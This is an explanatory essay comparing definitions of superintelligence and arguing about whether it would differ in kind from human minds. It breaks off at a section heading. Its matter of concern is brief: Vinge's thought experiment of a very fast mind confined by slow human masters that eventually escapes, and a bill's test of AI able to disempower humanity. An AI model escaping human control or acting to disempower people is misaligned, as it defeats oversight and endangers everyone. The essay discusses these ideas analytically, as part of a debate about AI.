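# Superintelligence: whether it would differ in kind from human intelligence, and the case for its arrival between 2028 and 2030

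## What does "superintelligence" mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every cognitive task. The word now nearly always refers to artificial intelligence, though in principle it could also cover an enhanced human or a very well organised group of people. Writers often shorten "artificial superintelligence" to ASI. Several companies say they aim to build it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left that company in 2024 to start a firm called Safe Superintelligence, and Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

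"Intelligence" here means the ability to perform well at cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing a disease, writing a program or learning a new subject from a few books. A system can have this ability whether or not it is conscious or reasons in steps like a person's. For example, people can agree that a chess program plays better than they do without settling either question. A superintelligence might also be unable to do manual work such as bricklaying, because the definition doesn't include physical skill.

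The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge helped make the passage famous. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *Technological Singularity* and listed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology.

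Most people now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence, depending on whether the advantage comes from faster thinking, greater numbers or better thinking. Bostrom's definition is a little looser than Good's, because "virtually all" allows for a few things at which people stay ahead, and "humans" could mean one person or a large organisation, whereas Good plainly meant a single person. Neither definition specifies how much "far" or "greatly" means.

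### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* gives the usual short distinction, that AGI matches human capabilities and superintelligence exceeds them. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains.

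The words "the best" matter in that definition because most adults cannot do research mathematics or plan heart surgery, so a system could exceed the typical adult at nearly everything and still trail the specialists. Much of the confusion comes from a level in between, where an AI equals the leading expert in every field but beats none of them. No human has ever had that range, since nobody is at once a leading cardiologist, tax lawyer and number theorist. Some people call such a system AGI and others call it superintelligence, and both have a reasonable case.

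Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for full automation of every human occupation. A machine that met the first description could presumably do most of what the second requires.

### Some machine-learning terms

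A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts step by step until the program's outputs fit the training data or score well. (Forecasters also build models in the ordinary sense, to predict AI progress.) A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has also become a rough measure of size in legislation. S. 2938, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, defines an "advanced" AI system as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which get the same performance out of less compute. Forecasters multiply the two to get *effective compute*, so a company that uses four times the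 compute with methods three times as efficient has raised its effective compute twelvefold. An *AI agent* is a model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, searching the web or sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step.

### From automated coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, has mostly stopped using the term AGI because people define it in so many ways. It instead uses a series of milestones, each with a test. The tests are thought experiments that nobody could run exactly as written, but they are far more definite than a phrase like "greatly exceeds".

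The first stage is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. To pass the test, an AI placed in such a company today, with every human programmer removed, must keep the work going as fast as it would with the human programmers and no AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents the same idea as a choice for management, in which the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

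Besides programming, AI research requires what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of deciding what is worth trying, picking experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, has that skill as well and makes human researchers unnecessary. It must pass the automated coder's test and, using 1% of the company's compute, match the research taste of an imaginary staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a plainer version, in which the company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers with no AI.

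The superintelligent AI researcher, or SIAR, is a more capable AI in the same occupation. Its lead over the best human researcher at the company is twice that researcher's lead over the median colleague. The definition covers only AI research, so an AI could be "superintelligent" in this sense whatever its ability in law or medicine.

Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, can match or beat the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the jobs in the United States that people can do remotely. It need not do them all at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. This excludes a system that is highly capable but needs too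 much computing power for each job. The forecasters say their model's treatment of the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

The last is ASI, which surpasses the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Doubling a gap in ability makes no sense without a unit. The forecasters' answer is to rank the AI among humans. Take the process that produced the relevant group of people, and imagine drawing from it without limit, as if from endless parallel Earths. Find the percentile at which the AI would fall in that unlimited population. Then convert the percentile into standard deviations above the median, using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Writing *s* for that number, the requirement is:

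*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)]

Suppose the best human at some task is five standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. The ASI must then be fifteen standard deviations above the median. If ability is normally distributed, fewer than one person in 10^50 would be that able. Only about 10^11 humans have ever lived, which is why the parallel Earths are needed.

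The "median professional" is also hypothetical. It means the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained professionally for the task. The forecasters define it this way so that the bar does not depend on a profession's size or the quality of its members. Otherwise, a field that admits only outstanding people would have a median close to its best, and the bar for ASI in that field would be oddly low.

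The AI Futures Project's definition of ASI is demanding, but it describes a difference of degree, a point very far up a scale that starts with ordinary people. An AI could also be beyond what the scale can measure. If there is a limit to what human brains can do, and no person on any number of Earths could do what the AI does, then the AI's percentile is 100 and the formula returns infinity. Such an AI would meet the definition, but the definition doesn't require an ASI to be like that.

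### How people use the word in 2026

Few people outside forecasting are this careful, and even forecasters disagree about which milestone to call superintelligence. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, for example, gave reasons in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) for now expecting "superintelligence by 2030", which he described as AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That is almost exactly what TED-AI means, one milestone short of the AI Futures Project's ASI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, so Patel's date for superintelligence and the project's date for AGI are forecasts of the same event.

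The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz sets a still lower bar. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people discussing timelines are often talking about different things, and says ASI typically means AI that can do "approximately all of the things better than you". The essay counts both the SAR and TED-AI as superintelligence, and keeps phrases such as "full superintelligence" for something more. The SAR fits Bostrom's definition poorly, since it might excel at only one occupation. Mowshowitz groups the two because an SAR could build its successors, so the broader kinds would follow quickly. People who doubt that prediction have good reason to keep the terms separate.

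Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the word for a range of systems. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the world might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026), though it is unclear what would count as an early version. Angelo (2026), writing for Fortune, reports Altman saying that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive could. Taken literally, this means a system might already be superintelligent before it reached that point. According to Deepali's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), Altman also said in the speech that more intellectual capacity may soon sit inside data centres than outside them. That would be a claim about the total amount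 of thinking, which a great many mediocre machines could make true.

OpenAI as a company has published a sharper definition. The policy paper presented in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) opens by defining superintelligence as AI capable of "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*. Allowing the humans AI assistance changes the test considerably. The AI Futures Project compares its SAR with human researchers who have no AI, whereas the humans in OpenAI's test have help that improves whenever AI does. If they may use the same system they are competing against, that system passes only when it does better alone than a brilliant person does working with it, which would mean that human judgement adds nothing.

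Legislators need a definition that a court can apply. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which somebody could easily modify to that level. "A broad range" is much less than "virtually all", and a determined lawyer could probably argue that some AI systems already on sale in 2026 qualify. The Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) instead describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Most people call a system that matches humans AGI, so the ban would reach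 AGI under the summary's wording but not under the Associated Press's.

Under Sanders and Casar's second test, which does not mention intelligence, a system counts as superintelligent if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system with narrow but very strong skills in hacking or persuasion might meet this test while failing every other definition given here. The earlier Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition includes both superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to CongressDocket's summary.

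In its loosest sense, the word may come to mean just AI. According to a line below the headline of The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026), President Trump had announced at the UN General Assembly that AI would be renamed "superintelligence".

| Who | Term | What the AI must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Ultraintelligent machine | Far surpass all intellectual activities | The cleverest individual |
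| Bostrom (2014) | Superintelligence | Greatly exceed performance in virtually all domains | Humans, level unstated |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | Equal or beat at virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts |
| AI Futures Project | ASI | Lead by twice the gap between best and median, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Equal or beat in every field | The best human experts |
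| OpenAI, via Patheos | Superintelligence | Outperform | The smartest humans with AI help |
| Sanders and Casar | Artificial superintelligence | Match or exceed across a broad range of tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | Humans, level unstated |

The same machine could therefore be illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill and superintelligent by Patel's definition, yet fall well short of the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI.

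Two questions remain. Would a superintelligence differ in kind from human minds, or would it only be faster, broader and more numerous? And when might one arrive? The questions are easy to confuse because people use the same word in both, and because many of the forecasts dated 2027 to 2030 concern AI that matches the best experts in every field. Someone could accept those dates and still doubt that a different kind of mind is coming.

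## How does a difference in kind differ from more speed or more minds?

### Weak and strong superhumanity

A computer that thought just as a person does, but a million times faster, would be superhuman only in speed. In the 1993 essay, Vinge calls this form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity", though he argues that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He asks the reader to imagine being locked at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about a year to plan for every half-minute that passed outside, and would sooner or later find a way out.

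"Strong superhumanity" is more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, but it is hard to believe it would learn any algebra, because dogs lack some ability that algebra requires and more time doesn't supply it.

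For some tasks, extra speed would not help certain minds match others. Comparing dogs with people doesn't settle whether anything could surpass people in the same way.

Vinge also doubted that a mind could achieve much through speed alone. He predicted that a weakly superhuman mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. Later in the essay, he wrote that a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, three thousand years pass in a little over a day. This is speculation, but it suggests that a fast mind could soon run out of new ideas.

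### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Vinge's weak superhumanity is roughly what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, and strong superhumanity is close to quality superintelligence. Bostrom adds a third, collective form.

A speed superintelligence, in the definition that the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* takes from Bostrom, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. It is best at serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Many long proofs are like this, and extra helpers are of little use because nobody can start on step 50 until somebody has finished step 49. A passage from Bostrom's book, which the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, puts the output of a millionfold speed-up at a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At a mere ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom writes, a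 mind could watch a dropped teacup descend for several hours. (From a height of one metre it would be about an hour and a quarter.)

The teacup example also shows the drawback of speed. A laboratory experiment that takes a day would seem to last 27 years, so a fast mind that needed experiments would spend most of its life waiting. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of Bostrom's book, mentions that such a mind could cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. But if the virtual world sped up along with its inhabitants, they would notice no change. This is one reason to treat a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as separate events, as *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter, 2012) does.

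A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. It suits work that its members can divide up and do at the same time. Companies are the closest thing to one today. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but that no number of employees could program an operating system in one minute.

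Dividing work has drawbacks that speeding it up doesn't. In the reading-group guide's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. The guide suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well. A group might still have an advantage because its members have different knowledge and habits of thought, although one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

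It is uncertain how much extra minds add in practice. In the discussion below the guide, a commenter, Phil Goetz, reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, total output hardly changed. Goetz blamed organisation, saying that scientists can't absorb or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries are made first. The early graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, and each one since has been harder. Goetz's count was informal, and a third commenter observed that every explanation offered fitted the same facts. On either account, a thousand times as many minds would make far fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries.

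A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the wording of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can solve problems that lesser minds can't solve in practice, but it need not be better or faster at the things people already do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity for the first time would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so the example relies on the reader's intuition about physicists. It also concerns only discovery, since plenty of average physicists have understood general relativity after someone explained it to them.

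The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each can do by itself. Bostrom thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could eventually build the others. A fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one, and a large organisation could divide the same research among its members. A mind of higher quality could design faster hardware or copy itself.

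If Bostrom is right, a company whose AIs were fast and numerous but only of expert quality might soon have better ones. But this wouldn't hold for every kind of mind, since a very fast dog would never design a cleverer dog. The forms have equal indirect reach only if the starting mind can already make progress on designing minds. People evidently can make some progress, since they build AI systems, but how far they can get is a separate question.

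### When would more time or more minds be enough?

Words like "qualitatively" are hard to test. It helps to suppose that a problem needs a single insight, and that a mind working on it has a fixed probability *p* of finding the insight in any given hour. The expected effort is then 1/*p* hours. If *n* copies of the mind work separately, each at *s* times human speed, the expected wait is about

1 / (*p* × *n* × *s*) hours.

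If a mind has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the answer in any given hour (*p* = 1/1,000), it needs a thousand hours on average, or about six weeks without sleep. A thousand copies need about an hour, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds in the first hour. Hardly anyone would say that a mind which saw the answer at once differed in kind from the thousand copies, because it would have saved them only about an hour.

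Now let *p* be 10^-12, or one in a trillion. The expected effort is a trillion hours, or about 114 million years of continuous work for one person. A profession of ten million people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need fifty years. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would need about 1.1 years. A problem that is hopeless for one person could therefore be an ordinary project for a company with enough computers.

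At *p* = 10^-30, the million fast copies would need about 10^18 years, some 80 million times the age of the universe. Success is still possible in principle, but too remote to plan on. At *p* = 0, the chance of success after *N* hours, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is zero for every *N*.

These cases give "a difference in kind" two meanings. One mind differs in kind from another in the practical sense if no *feasible* amount of extra time or number of extra lesser minds would close the gap between them, and in the absolute sense if no amount would close it even in principle. The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be an absolute gap between people and any other mind, but his view is compatible with an enormous practical gap.

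Whether a gap is unbridgeable in the practical sense depends on the budget. A government may be able to bridge a gap that a university cannot, and such a gap shrinks as computing gets cheaper, whereas an absolute gap does not change. The two are very hard to tell apart by observation, because a mind with *p* = 10^-30 and a mind with *p* = 0 would both fail every test that anyone could run in practice. Somebody who believes a gap is absolute therefore needs a theory of what the lesser mind is missing, as well as a record of its failures.

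The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one AI have the same training and probably the same blind spots. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that their shared way of thinking can reach the insight at all, then a million or even a billion copies have at most a 10% chance of success. A smaller group of minds that think differently might do better. In Vinge's tape loop, a single mind has the same problem over time, because its later hours repeat its earlier ones.

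The arithmetic can also understate the chance of success, because it leaves out partial progress. Suppose an insight has ten steps, and a mind has a 1/1,000 chance of finding any given step in an hour. If all ten must come together in the same hour, the probability of success in any hour is 10^-30, and the expected wait is many times the age of the universe. If the mind can instead recognise each correct step and write it down before looking for the next, the expected effort is 10,000 hours, or less than fourteen months. Much therefore depends on whether the hardest problems divide into steps that a lesser mind could recognise as progress.

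For the absolute sense too, *p* should cover both finding the answer and recognizing that it is right. A dog walking on a keyboard has a tiny chance of typing a correct proof, so if that counted, no gap would ever be absolute. It shouldn't count, because the dog could not tell the proof from the rest of its typing.

### The 1998 exchange over Vinge's claim

Vinge had described the world after superhuman intelligence as unknowable, which many readers took to mean an absolute gap. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set out to have the idea examined critically. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that 13 of the 34 people invited to comment did so. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians, a futurist mailing list.

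Vinge noticed that the objections had changed. In earlier conversations, most sceptics had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind. Most of these commenters accepted that this was possible and disputed the unknowability instead. One exception was the philosopher Max More, who found human-level AI fairly plausible but the further step to superintelligence much more remote. Hanson mainly disputed Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. He argued that once a creature has human-level cognition, it can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly.

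Vinge conceded that there was no "killer argument" against this, and made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but increasingly found a more "level-headed" picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. Its advantage would come from a vast society of unconscious processes that gave it extraordinarily good intuition.

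This picture somewhat blurs the line between collective and quality superintelligence. Vinge describes a mind made up of lesser agents with something like a human in charge, in effect an organisation that would look like a genius to outsiders. Bostrom also allows that a group would become a single intellect if its members became integrated enough. Which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary of an individual.

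Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording but disputed the timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of improvement could produce minds very hard for us to envision. Vinge expected the same within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Both objections are about speed, so they count for less against a mind that is better in some other way.

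In a 2008 interview, which Orban later republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. He also said he was more pessimistic than most people about seeing past the transition.

### The ASI bar in chess

To meet the AI Futures Project's bar for ASI, an AI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Chess is a good illustration of such a gap because its rating system measures playing strength.

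The system is due to the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

The formula predicts that two players with equal ratings will each score 50%. A typical grandmaster is rated near 2,500 and the strongest human player near 2,850, so it predicts that the strongest player will score about 88% against the grandmaster. The bar for superhuman chess is twice that 350-point gap above the strongest human, or about 3,550. A player at that level would score about 98% against the strongest human, for example by winning 96 games in a hundred and drawing the other four.

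The leading chess engines, such as Stockfish, have ratings of roughly 3,600 on the main engine lists, depending on the hardware and the time allowed per move. On paper they meet the threshold, but an Elo rating only measures a player's strength relative to others in the same pool, and humans and engines are rated in separate pools. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions for games between engines exactly as accurate as before. The engines are certainly stronger than any human, but subtracting a human rating of 2,850 from 3,600 doesn't show precisely how much stronger.

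The result also depends on who counts as a median professional. If that player were rated 2,300 instead of 2,500, the gap would be 550 points and the bar would rise by 400 points to 3,950, which is above the usual engine ratings.

No gap in skill between chess players who can follow the rules is absolute, because the game is finite and anyone with unlimited time and paper could find the best move by working through every continuation. But there are more than 10^44 legal positions, and a billion computers each checking a billion positions per second would need over three billion billion years to check them all. Matching Stockfish requires far less than perfect play. Whether a large team of grandmasters could do it without computer help, given months for each move, is an empirical question that Stockfish's 700-point rating lead doesn't settle.

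### Does intelligence have a scale?

"Twice the gap" makes sense in chess because Elo built the scale so that equal differences in rating mean equal odds. A lead of 350 points gives odds of about 7.5 to 1, and doubling the lead to 700 points squares the odds, to about 56 to 1. "Twice the rating" has no meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

Most abilities have no agreed scale of this kind, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose the median professional solves a problem in 100 hours and the best human solves it in 10. Measured in hours, the best human leads by 90, so an AI with twice that lead over the best human would have to finish in minus 170 hours, which is impossible. Measured in ratios, the best human is ten times faster than the median professional, so the AI would have to be 100 times (ten times ten) faster than the best human and finish in six minutes.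 Both calculations follow the rule and rank the three in the same order.

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by converting rarity into standard deviations, which gives a definite number. That number measures how rare a person that good would be in the human population, but it doesn't directly measure how much more such a person could get done.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that an intelligence explosion need not involve an explosion of speed, so something other than speed must increase. He describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison of distances also needs a scale that is valid for mice, people and machines. Chalmers avoids the problem by arguing about any capacity, labelled *G*, that meets two conditions: systems with more *G* can design systems with still more, and *G* loosely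 tracks the other abilities people care about.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a critical piece for IEET, a technology think-tank, objects that *G*, the abilities it tracks and the mapping between them are all unspecified. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to measure *G*, but it weakens the logical argument less, because that argument needs only some such capacity to exist. Still, the label gives readers who doubt that the capacity exists little reason to change their minds. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related objection to Bostrom, arguing that his book relies on three different conceptions of intelligence.

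Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. To turn that into one number, somebody has to list the types of task, weight them by importance and combine the scores. Schemes that are about equally reasonable will give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman ability in others, and occasional errors, even in areas where it is brilliant, that few people would make.

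Their argument makes it hard to claim that one mind is, in general, twice as far ahead as another. It is a much weaker objection to the practical and absolute senses of a difference in kind, because neither needs a scale of intelligence. Both depend on whether a lesser mind could solve a particular problem, and the practical sense also limits the time and copies available. The answer may vary between problems, so the same AI could do work that no human effort could match in one field and be no better than a competent student in another.

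## Why think minds far better than ours are possible?

These distinctions would matter little if human minds were already close to the best possible. People who think we are nowhere near that limit usually point to comparisons with chimpanzees, the physics of brains and chips, the differences between people, or chess and Go. Most of these arguments make a better case for a mind that does far more of what people do than for a different kind of mind.

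### Chimpanzees and humans

The argument from chimpanzees has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The biological difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's is modest.
2. The difference in what the two species have achieved is vast.
3. Nothing suggests that gains of this kind stop at the human brain.
4. Therefore, another modest change could produce minds about as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

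Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, says in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. He thinks most of the gap in intelligence comes from better mental "software", because evolution would have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough. He also sees no sign that each successive improvement in hominid brains took evolution ten times as long as the one before, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

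Yudkowsky also ranks the ways of improving a thinking system. He says adding more minds helps least, making them bigger or faster helps more, and improving their design helps most. In computer chess, a modern program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. He also says no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output. If that is literally true, people and chimpanzees differ in kind in the absolute sense.

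The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives good reasons to doubt that brains explain most of the difference in achievement. In *The Secret of Our Success*, he argues that people owe their dominance far more to knowledge built up over many generations than to individual cleverness. He describes well-equipped European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people had raised families for centuries. The explorers had the same brains as the locals but lacked their know-how. The timing also fits, since people with brains like ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for over 95% of that time nobody farmed, wrote or smelted metal. Magnus Vinding similarly argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the great leap came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Even *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper sceptical of the value of general intelligence,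 calls cumulative culture arguably the most distinctive feature of that intelligence in humans.

If culture caused most of the human leap in ability, AI may have no comparable leap ahead. Quintin Pope explains why in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* An animal starts learning almost from scratch, and nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on what they knew, progress sped up sharply. AI developers don't throw away everything a model has learned after each small change to its design, so they have no such loss to fix. Their models also learn much of human culture from human writing.

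The usual reply is that culture needs a brain that can absorb it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that predates the book of the same name, credits our brains with the accumulation of knowledge as well as the individual ideas. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs, but none has added to human knowledge. Yudkowsky also takes the problem seriously, and devotes a subsection of *New report*, his outline of the 2013 paper, to dividing the credit between individual smartness and a one-time gain. Both sides are probably partly right. The capacity for culture is biological, but most of the visible gap in achievement arose after people already had that capacity, so we can't infer much from a Moon landing about how much better a single human brain is than a chimpanzee's.

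Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so a simple change could make a huge difference to those abilities, much as a person who has never practised the piano can improve a great deal in a month. AI companies, by contrast, work on usefulness all the time, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in this argument. The first is that our own rise would have looked far more gradual if evolution had favoured a talent for culture from the start. The second is that AI developers will never stop working on what makes their systems more capable. Both claims concern how suddenly better minds might arrive, and neither is a reason to think such minds impossible. The first even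 supports their possibility, because a trait that evolution began to favour only recently is unlikely to be near its limit.

The comparison with chimpanzees supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. People and chimpanzees do seem to differ in kind, at least in the practical sense that chimpanzees aren't going to learn algebra. So gaps like this can exist, and a fairly small biological change can produce one. But our ancestors may have crossed a threshold where a species can store ideas and build on them, and the comparison gives no evidence of a second threshold above that one.

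In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AIs might improve on human culture by copying their memories whole, whereas people have to put knowledge into speech or writing for others to interpret. The researchers find it plausible that culture among superintelligences would eventually evolve much faster than ours. That would be an enormous advantage, but the superintelligences would still be accumulating knowledge as we do, only faster.

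### Brains and data centres

The physical argument is simpler: what a mind can do depends on its hardware, and our brains are very far from the limits of physics, so minds with better hardware could far exceed ours. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the brain "an extremely specific and limited organ" and lists its constraints, including cell count, energy, signalling frequency, memory and the reliability of its parts.

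Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, gave the figures in a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

| | Human brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
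| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Legg answered "absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible. The figures are round, and other reasonable choices would change them somewhat but would not bring any of the ratios close to one. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom put the ratio for signal speed at about two million, presumably because he had a faster nerve fibre in mind.

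A data centre with ten million times the brain's power does less than ten million times its thinking, because the brain uses energy more efficiently. As *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) explains, neurons and synapses store information where they process it, whereas computer chips spend energy moving data back and forth. Only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, which also saves power. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the brain's internal signalling is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit on energy efficiency for wiring laid out like the brain's. But the brain runs on only 20 watts. Even if a 200-megawatt data centre got a hundred times less thinking out of each watt, it would do the work of 100,000 brains.

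Legg's comparisons are all of size and speed, so they leave open whether a larger, faster mind would think better or only do more thinking. The same is true of two of his analogies, a dragster that outruns any sprinter and a crane that outlifts any person. A crane can raise a steel beam that no crowd of people could get their hands around, but it is still lifting, which people also do.

Extra hardware could improve the quality of thought by enlarging working memory, which Genewein and colleagues include in their list of digital advantages. Suppose the explanation of a disease lies in how three facts out of a thousand fit together. At a minute each, one researcher would need almost 1,400 working years to check all of the roughly 166 million possible trios, though a thousand researchers could finish in seventeen months. If the explanation involved five facts, the search would take nearly 70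 million working years, which no research budget would cover. A system that could consider all thousand facts together might notice the pattern. This would be a difference in kind in practice, but not an absolute one, because the researchers would find the explanation eventually. Real researchers also have better methods than trying every combination.

Real machines also need good methods, because more hardware isn't much use without them. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly. They also relay Neil Lawrence's worry that great bandwidth might be a handicap. People take in and give out information slowly, so they have to form compact, deep concepts to predict and explain anything. A machine that can take in whole libraries may never need to form such concepts.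 Training on human writing seems to give models some grasp of human concepts, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is enough.

The physical comparison is therefore very good evidence that minds could be much faster and more numerous than ours. It is weaker evidence for a practical difference in kind, which also depends on finding designs that use the hardware well, and it is no evidence for an absolute difference. Genewein and colleagues make a similar qualification when they say that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not" if one counts collectives of AIs.

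### Human variation and evolutionary accident

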